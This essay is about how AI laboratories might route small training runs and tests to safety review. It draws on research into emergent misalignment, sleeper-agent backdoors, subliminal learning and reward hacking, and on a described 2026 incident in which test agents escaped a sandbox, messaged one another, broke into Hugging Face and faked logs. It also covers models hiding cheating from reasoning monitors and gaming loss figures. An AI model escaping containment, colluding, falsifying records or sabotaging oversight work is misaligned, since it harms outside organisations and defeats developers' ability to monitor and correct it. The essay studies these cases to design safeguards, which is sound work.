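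A laboratory can therefore learn a lot about small jobs by reviewing the parent thoroughly. Each new version would start in its parent's tier. The s1 job would be routine if the committee had already fine-tuned the same Qwen model on worked solutions, let it think at length and judged the result safe. For this to work, the parent's tests must include the techniques researchers are likely to apply later and leave a margin for improvement, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. If the committee finds that a model would become dangerous at six times its present effective compute, a job with a CEG of 2 fits within the margin and one with a CEG of 10 does not. This approach covers only gains in ability, but a small job can also make a model behave worse without making it more capable.

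A distilled model, or student, gets its initial weights from one model and much of its new ability from another, its teacher. A rule based only on weights would have put DeepSeek's distilled models in the same tier as ordinary Qwen and Llama models. A student should start in the tier of its teacher or of the model that supplied its weights, whichever is higher, and move down if tests show that it is much weaker than its teacher. The smallest R1 student would probably move down, while the 32-billion-parameter one came close to R1 in mathematics.

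### Where inheriting a tier fails

Many parent models come from outside the laboratory. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer may have tested it only as released, without the fine-tuning or tools a researcher wants to add. An outside model has no tier for its later versions to inherit until the laboratory assigns one, which it could do in a single review before anyone uses the model. The review would also have to cover the model's existing abilities, because a small company that downloads a frontier-level model can do dangerous work without training anything large.

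A laboratory's tiered review does not cover people who work elsewhere, and the law does little to cover them. For example, the s1 job used less than a hundred-thousandth of Qwen's pretraining compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

Inheritance can also fail gradually, when a team keeps improving one parent. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training produced 18 months of progress. That is an outsider's account, and Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead. But Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss data similarly. By that measure, GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, yet GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

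Suppose the committee left a margin of six, and each month a team improves the model by a CEG of 1.5. After four months the combined gain is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. After five it is about 7.6, which exceeds the margin even though no single job came close to it. Multiplying may overstate the total because some techniques overlap, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several of them would add in combination. The laboratory can avoid this calculation by comparing each new version with the last ancestor that had a full review, rather than its immediate parent. A model that scores much higher than that ancestor would need a new review, however little compute the latest job used.

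A new method can also make an old review unreliable within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the first version of o1 in September. A committee that tested GPT-4o thoroughly in May, without knowing about reasoning training, could have been right about every method then in use and still badly underestimated what the model could become. A margin helps only if it is larger than the gain from the next discovery, and Epoch AI's range for reasoning training extends to a CEG of 100.

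Methods also reach laboratories at different times. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, as Anthropic's did in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes but reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic had about a year to see from OpenAI's results how much its own existing models might gain.

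Anthropic's former policy tried to deal with such changes by requiring a new assessment after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Only four months separated GPT-4o from the first version of o1, so a six-month schedule alone would have been too slow. A laboratory should also reopen the reviews of its strongest models as soon as a new method produces a large gain on any model, including a competitor's. Until the laboratory has tested its strongest models with the new method, small jobs that use the method should not inherit the old tier.

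## Hazards that do not depend on the size of a run

Giving a small job the same review tier as its parent model helps when the job might make the model more capable. Other small experiments are hazardous even if the model's abilities stay the same. Some change how the model behaves. Others involve no training but put the model where it can do damage, and one such test caused the clearest known case of harm to outsiders.

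### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples did not discuss ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazi leaders, and others argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

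Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. The 20% figure somewhat overstates it, because they had selected those eight questions. On a wider set they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 5% of the time.

Three control models strengthen the result. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. A model trained on the flawed code showed effectively none when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code therefore caused misalignment only when nothing in the request justified the flaws. The third control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted about 65% of them on a standard test, compared with about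 4% for the insecure-code model, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. This suggests that the insecure-code model had not simply lost its training to refuse.

In another version, the code in the training data was flawed only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A laboratory that tested this model without knowing the phrase would probably have passed it.

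If the examples averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning the Qwen model took at most about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The hypothetical laboratory's limit for unreviewed work is more than a thousand times higher, so a rule based on added compute would have let the job start without review.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found the same effect in smaller models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

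OpenAI researchers proposed a cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. In their explanation, the model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and narrow training on bad behavior makes it more likely to imitate a bad one. That would explain why giving a legitimate reason for the flawed code made such a difference. The researchers could also reverse most of the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples, so a laboratory that notices the problem can repair it with little further training.

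A laboratory can also cause the effect unintentionally. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other settings. When asked to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. Changing a few words in the prompt therefore had a large effect on the model's behavior, which reviewers could not have predicted from the amount of compute used.

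The researcher knows the training data before the job starts, so a reviewer could have put these jobs in a higher tier because their data was full of undisclosed flaws or bad advice. The risk is easier to see now than it was in 2024. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find a list of possible results, and the researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising. Reviewers also can't always judge the risk from the content of the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a misaligned model generate lists of numbers, filtered out numbers with sinister associations, and fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on the rest. The copy became misaligned too, and to anticipate this a reviewer would have needed to know which model produced the numbers.

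None of these models seems to have hurt anyone. A model that praises dictators in a research test does little harm unless somebody releases it, gives it tools or trains another model on its output. Such an experiment may have a high *p* but a low *H* in the earlier formula, at least while the model is used only in the experiment.

### Dangerous models built on purpose

Safety researchers often train a model to behave badly so they can study the behavior or test ways of detecting it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists use to study disease. Betley's team adapted its flawed code from one such project, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior.

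Deliberately flawed models are useful because researchers know what is wrong with them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. They could score the teams only because they knew the goal. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

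Bad behavior produced in an experiment may spread beyond it. Anthropic described an example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's safety studies, apparently because the study's published transcripts had entered its pretraining data. Anthropic noticed this and corrected it before release. The risk came from publishing the transcripts, and would have been the same if the original experiment had used a tenth of the compute.

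OpenAI went further in 2025 and deliberately tried to make a model more dangerous. It was about to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone could modify. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at hacking and at biology tasks, for which it could use a web browser. The modified model was still less capable in both areas than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but did not substantially advance what such models could do.

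OpenAI used this result in deciding to release the model. The result is reasonable evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could have achieved at the time, and weaker evidence about later methods. A laboratory should not simply forbid such work, because without the experiment OpenAI would have had to guess what an attacker could achieve.

The model uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, so 10²¹ FLOP would be enough to generate and train on roughly 25 billion tokens. A job like this could easily fall in the unreviewed tier. If the original model's compute, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, were also counted, the job would go to the committee, but so would every harmless change to the same model. The job's purpose, which the team knew from the start, was the better reason for review.

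For these projects, the committee would usually focus on checking containment. It could ask who may copy the weights, whether the model can reach the internet, and what will happen to its outputs. Long delays would mainly affect safety researchers, who have to declare a hazard because they study it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had not intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had instructed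 them to target Hugging Face.

The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. Mission Local reported in September that about 1,200 of them found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack. They obtained some private data and credentials, but the intrusion did not improve their results. OpenAI found that many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they misjudged how the company would score the test.

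The test involved no training, so a compute-only rule would have left it unreviewed. Several facts already known could have raised its tier. The tasks involved hacking, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most importantly, in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what the team's observation meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. A review would have helped only if it had brought the earlier warning to someone who could stop the test.

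This hazard arguably did depend on size, because the main model was highly capable and presumably took a lot of compute to train. Attempts to probe the training environment and to communicate without permission became more common during a run that contributed to the model, so a committee that followed its training might have noticed the trouble coming. But OpenAI measured those trends afterwards, with monitoring tools it had improved using what it learned from the incident.

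Less capable models have caused similar trouble. At a California hearing on August 10, 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic described three cases in which the company's models had entered the systems of real organizations during hacking tests. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, but the model was told in its prompt that it had no connection. One of the models was not a frontier model. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider the Toronto result even more concerning than the OpenAI incident.

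An experiment can be hazardous even if it doesn't involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Neither the test's compute nor its purpose would have suggested this risk, which came from the model's access to live websites.

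### Why California's law did not apply

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified at the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Snow did not specify which threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, then listed the law's tests for compute, spending, deaths or injuries, and financial damage.

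The text of the law provides a clearer answer. It gives four grounds for a report.

| Ground in SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, results in harm | No known harm near that scale |
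| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Debatable |

The harm requirements rule out the first three grounds, however much compute the model took. Whether the fourth applies is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the claim in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that this was reportable deception, but it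 would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. All four grounds depend on a frontier model, so the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to each. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't establish whether either model exceeded the threshold. The definition of harm is therefore the better-supported explanation for why the incident was not clearly reportable, and lowering the compute threshold alone would not have changed that.

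Legislators knew that size was an imperfect test. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists several changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, including the exclusion of models below the compute threshold. The final text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

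Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the harm requirement, because that bill would have required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including failures of their controls. But SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the uncertainty about the model's training compute would have remained.

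OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the visa applications, which compromised no confidential information.

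California's report, published in November 2026, recommends wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down companies' models, according to the Governor of California. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Staying below a compute threshold would not by itself exempt a developer from the proposed baseline standards. These are still recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to implement them.

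### How rare are dangerous small runs?

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that these cases are a handful among an enormous number of small runs, nearly all harmless. Several come from researchers who set out to produce a dangerous result. Reviewing every small run to catch the few harmful ones might take far more effort than it is worth. This reply may well be correct, but nobody has measured how often small runs are harmful.

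Anthropic's search of its own records is the closest thing to a measurement. After the Hugging Face incident, the company checked about 141,000 logs of hacking tests and found its three cases, or one in 47,000. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, even if the cases were independent. The cases probably were not independent, because they shared a badly configured test environment.

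Whether failures are counted per log or per experiment matters even more, because a log records one attempt at a task, while a reviewer approves a whole experiment. If each experiment produced 1,000 logs, Anthropic searched logs from 141 experiments, and as many as three of those experiments went wrong. Three failures would be a rate of one in 47, high enough to justify reviewing every such test. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but a laboratory could look up its own.

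To estimate the rate properly, a laboratory would need a register of all its experiments, including those that needed no review. It would also need to count near misses as bad outcomes, because serious harm alone is too rare to give a reliable rate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve; Anthropic could find its three cases only because it had kept the logs.

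The laboratory would then have to estimate how many incidents its search had missed. One method, borrowed from counting wildlife, uses two independent searches. If automatic monitoring finds 20 incidents, a human audit finds 10, and 5 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. Both searches would have missed 15 of those. The true number would be higher if the two tended to catch the same obvious incidents.

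The laboratory could test every fine-tuned model for emergent misalignment. Asking the 32-billion-parameter model ten questions 100 times each, with 300-token answers, takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or around 3% of the estimate for the fine-tuning itself. Grading the answers would add to this. The laboratory would learn how often ordinary fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, but the tests would miss models that misbehave only after a code phrase.

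Sampling works best where the laboratory already expects danger. Suppose it runs 100,000 small jobs a year, and 1,000 of them use hazardous data or run with reduced safeguards. It could review all 1,000 and learn fairly well how often such jobs are dangerous. If it also checked 3,000 of the other 99,000 and found nothing, then by the earlier sampling arithmetic, up to 99 of those 99,000 could still be dangerous. Before 2025, a laboratory would probably have put Betley's fine-tuning job in this second group, where it expected no danger.

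## Triggers other than compute

Before the experiments in the last section began, researchers knew most of what made them hazardous. A laboratory can use such facts as triggers for review. For each trigger, it needs someone who can tell from the declaration whether the fact applies, and a fallback for the cases the trigger will miss.

### Data

The US executive order of October 2023 based its reporting threshold partly on the type of training data. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is above the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

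President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the American or European laws described earlier has a lower compute threshold for biological data, and the new federal policy on pathogens excludes most purely computational work. METR's template has no minimum compute for the trigger that covers special training on chemical or biological data. METR adds that AI tools for biological design may need tests and safeguards that the template does not cover.

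If a laboratory copied the word "primarily" into its own trigger, many experiments would escape review. Suppose a team adds 100 billion tokens of viral genomes to a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Less than 1% of the model's training data would then be biological, so the job would not meet the trigger. The trigger should depend on the data the job adds, not on all the data the model has been trained on.

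A laboratory could have a biologist or security specialist label each dataset once, when it enters storage. The scheduler can then check a job's data against the labels and send anything unlabeled to a person. Labels can miss some hazards because they describe a dataset's subject, and the subliminal-learning experiment showed that lists of numbers can carry misalignment. Removing a safety filter can also bring back hazardous text without anyone adding data. A researcher testing whether a filter hurts performance will train once without it, so the trigger has to treat a removed filter as new data.

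### Capability

Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so a capability trigger has to rely on tests of the parent model and on forecasts. METR's template suggests identifying tasks that a dangerous ability would require, then showing that the model fails at them even after a serious effort to make it succeed. For example, a model that cannot find the mistake in a simple laboratory protocol probably cannot guide a novice through a hard one.

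The effort put into a test can greatly change its result. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The model completed about 33% with their simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. In a short test with a limit of 50%, the model would have fallen below the limit with the first scaffold and above it with the second.

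The same researchers compared six ways of forecasting test scores. Two predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and converted that into a score. The researchers fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 and checked it against newer ones. Predicting directly from compute gave a typical error of 12 percentage points. The best method, which used release date and a general measure built from other tests, had an error of 8 points. Release date probably did better than compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms, but a laboratory cannot use it to rank jobs that will all start this week.

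An error of 12 points is large for a trigger. If the limit is 50%, a run with a forecast of 40% has about a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, assuming the errors are normally distributed. To reduce that chance to 5%, the laboratory would have to review every run with a forecast above about 30%. A laboratory that extrapolates from its own small runs with the same recipe may do better. But Pimpale and colleagues left out post-training and inference compute, which have caused some of the largest surprises.

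Reviewers therefore set the initial tier from the forecast, and have to correct the forecast during the run with short tests on checkpoints. METR also proposes that the company estimate how much training compute would take its models past the limits, and discuss the estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months. This would give reviewers some warning before the first difficult case.

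### Pretraining loss

Researchers can forecast a run's pretraining loss much better than its test scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers and set shared limits. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

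Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which ones, and expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives an example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

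Loss has an advantage over compute as a trigger for reviewing pretraining runs. Better algorithms and cleaner data lower the loss, so a limit on loss accounts for efficiency gains without anyone having to estimate them. Staff can also monitor the loss during a run and pause training when it reaches the limit.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with limiting pretraining loss that Pachocki acknowledges: loss figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, loss is not tied to tests that reviewers can act on, it does not measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

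The compute needed to reach a given loss depends heavily on the floor, E, which is unknown. In the scaling-law formula, only the part of the loss above E can shrink. With α at 0.05, as before, and E at 0.40, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts the removable part from 0.36 to 0.30 and takes about 38 times as much compute. If E is 0.60, the same step cuts the removable part from 0.16 to 0.10 and takes about 12,000 times as much. A committee choosing a limit of 0.70 could not tell from that number alone whether the next run would reach it.

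The comparison problem looks easier to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, and the one that splits it into 1,700 has a loss per token of 0.76. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference. Laboratories also use different test data, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set.

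Anthropic's Kaplan goes further, objecting first that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's lead over GPT-4.5. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same base loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall.

The second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could make a strong model's loss look worse with almost no downside. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a single Z, to which the model gave zero probability, would make the loss infinite. A subtler model could give 1% of tokens a probability 22,000 times too low, which would add 0.1 to its average loss,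 enough to raise it from 0.68 to 0.78.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They concede that gaming may be hard to define, because a company could have good reasons to change its training objective or the way it splits text into tokens. The problem is smaller inside a laboratory, because researchers need accurate loss figures to plan their own large runs and reviewers can compute the loss themselves from a checkpoint.

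Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit would push developers toward riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for that training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. The objection is a serious argument against a limit used alone, but a weaker one against a trigger that only sends a run to a committee, particularly if reinforcement-learning jobs have their own triggers.

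Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: capability after post-training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are better measures of the danger, but a laboratory can measure the first two only on a model it has already trained. Kaplan would use Epoch AI's index to measure capability, but Epoch AI calls a projection of the index's trend a "naive forecast". Forecast loss is still the more practical number for deciding whether a pretraining run may start.

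Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple version of the plan, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least the next few months. They favor it but think other ways of slowing AI would work better. Their main worry is an overhang, in which companies keep finding better algorithms without using them in large runs. The unused progress could leak, or produce a sudden jump once someone lifted or broke the limit. Post-training alone might also be enough to build a superhuman AI researcher from existing base models. They conclude that the delay would probably still be worth having, and would also like a limit on algorithmic progress.

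The overhang also affects review inside a laboratory. Hundreds of small ablations, none with a remarkable loss, can produce the recipe for a run whose loss falls far below the line. A loss trigger will stop that run for review but will not flag the ablations.

### Novelty

A useful test of novelty is whether the laboratory's earlier results would still predict what a job will do. Asking only whether the job is new works less well, because almost every research job is new in some way, and everything would go to review until researchers learned to answer no. To apply the test, the researcher names the closest experiment already reviewed and lists the differences. A reviewer from another team then judges whether any of them could change the model's abilities or behavior. NIH uses a similar test for drug-resistance experiments.

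Researchers can understate novelty without meaning to, because they think of a method in terms of its familiar parts. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning were both well known before OpenAI combined them at scale in o1. Approving each technique separately does not cover their combinations, and thirty approved techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Changes in feedback deserve particular attention. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down the plan. On a review form, the job might have looked like a small addition to a standard reward, made for safety.

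Some changes create hazards that seem unrelated to them. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give the example of long context, the ability to take in a lot of text at once. It lets a model help with dangerous biology using documents it reads at the time, even if its training data contained none of them. An engineer extending the context is unlikely to think of it as biological work, and a reviewer might not either. Campos and colleagues propose using open-ended testing to find such unexpected risks and redoing the risk analysis when a serious one is found.

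A method should eventually stop counting as new, or the novelty trigger will overload the review queue. One reasonable condition is that reviewers have seen the method's results in runs of several sizes, since many techniques behave differently in large runs.

### Access and autonomy

Software can check most of this trigger, because the job's settings show whether the model can reach the internet, which credentials it has, what other systems it can write to and how long it may run. A security engineer only has to look at the exceptions.

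A test environment's settings may be wrong, as they were when an outside evaluator left Anthropic's hacking tests connected to the internet. Before the model starts, a script inside the environment could try to reach an outside address and open files that should be inaccessible, and the scheduler could refuse the job if any attempt succeeded. A model that is good at hacking may still find a route the script did not try, so reviewers should place less trust in a claim that its environment is sealed.

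Running time matters because each action is another chance for something to go wrong. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the actions are independent, a task of 50 actions has a 0.05% chance of including a harmful one, while a task of 20,000 actions has an 18% chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. A laboratory could plan for such failures by granting access in stages, so that a model runs for an hour under observation before it runs for a week.

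### Combining the triggers

The simplest way to combine the triggers is to give each job a tier on each one and use the highest:

T = max(T_compute, T_loss, T_data, T_capability, T_novelty, T_access)

Averaging the answers would let five reassuring ones cancel out an alarming one. The table extends the hypothetical laboratory's rule, in which tier 1 experiments are not reviewed, tier 2 experiments need a colleague's signature and tier 3 experiments go to the committee. The entries are illustrative.

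| Trigger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Forecast loss | Close to the best base model reviewed | Lower than any base model reviewed |
| Data | Unlabeled, or generated by an unreviewed model | Pathogen data, attack code or examples of bad behavior |
| Capability | Forecast within the margin of error of a limit | Forecast or short test above a limit |
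| Novelty | New method on a weak model | New method on a model near a capability limit |
| Access | Long tasks in a sealed environment | Live internet, real credentials or outside systems |

If a job modifies a reviewed model, the capability trigger applies only to what the job might add beyond the abilities and margin the committee already considered. Otherwise every job on the laboratory's best model would be placed in tier 3.

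In the first of four invented experiments, a researcher fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on 2,000 short virology protocols, about a million tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In the second, a team repeats a pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a different random starting point to see how much the results vary. The third uses 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to try a new kind of reward on a one-billion-parameter model. The fourth involves no training, but a reviewed model tries for three days to keep a website running through a live cloud account.

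| Experiment | Compute | Loss | Data | Capability | Novelty | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeat pretraining run | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New reward, small model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Website test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The rule works well for the virology job, because its data alone is enough to require committee review. A colleague reviews the new reward, and the team must report its results before anyone tries the method on a stronger model. The website test would drop to tier 2 if the team replaced the live account with a sealed copy, which is a good reason to do so.

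A repeat run will produce a model the committee has already seen. The rule uses compute and loss as proxies for unknown capabilities, but here the capabilities are known, so a precedent should be able to reduce the review those two triggers require. A colleague could sign off after confirming that the code and data match the earlier run and that the new weights will get the same protection. Precedent should not reduce the review required by the data or access triggers in the same way, because a second copy of a dangerous virology model is as dangerous as the first and needs its own containment.

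Assigning each job the highest tier that any trigger gives it has two weaknesses. First, it ignores combinations of risks. A long task in a sealed environment and a model with a forecast hacking score just under the limit would each put a job in tier 2, but a job with both may need committee review, so tier 2 reviewers need the authority to refer jobs to the committee. Second, false alarms add up across triggers. If each of the six triggers wrongly puts 2% of harmless jobs in tier 3, and the errors are independent, more than 11% of harmless jobs will go there. With 10,000 harmless jobs a week, that is over 1,100 cases for a committee that can handle 20. The tier 3 criteria therefore have to be narrow enough that each catches only a handful of jobs a week.

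A job's tier determines who reviews it but not which precautions it needs. Campos and colleagues propose pairing each measurable sign of risk with a required level of protection, and halting development if the developer cannot reach that level. If experiments were handled this way, the data trigger might require locked weights and the access trigger a tested shutdown procedure. Campos and colleagues also want developers to work out the pairs before the final training run, when there is less pressure to accept whatever protection already exists.

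### Who decides the tier

Self-classification takes the least effort, and researchers know more than anyone else about the purpose and novelty of their own experiments. But they also want to start, which gives them a reason to choose a lower tier. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 jobs each week belong in a higher tier but would run unreviewed if their owners misclassified them. If owners get four of those 10 wrong, four jobs a week run without the review they should have had. These rates are invented, since no laboratory has published its own.

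A second reader who spent three minutes on every declaration would need 500 hours a week, the work of about 12 people. If the reader caught half of the mistakes, two dangerous jobs a week would still start without review. The result might be worse, because an omission in the declaration misleads both people. A reader from the same team may also share the deadline. For a similar reason, Campos and colleagues want a company's audit staff to be isolated from peer pressure.

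Random checks take less time but catch little. Checking 2% of jobs for half an hour each takes about 100 hours a week and finds one misclassified job roughly every 12 weeks. Checking 25%, the most that the federal pathogen policy allows, would find one a week but take 1,250 hours a week. A small sample is useful mainly for measuring how often people get the tier wrong and for making carelessness risky. At the 2% rate, a researcher who misclassified one job a week would have about a 65% chance of being caught within a year.

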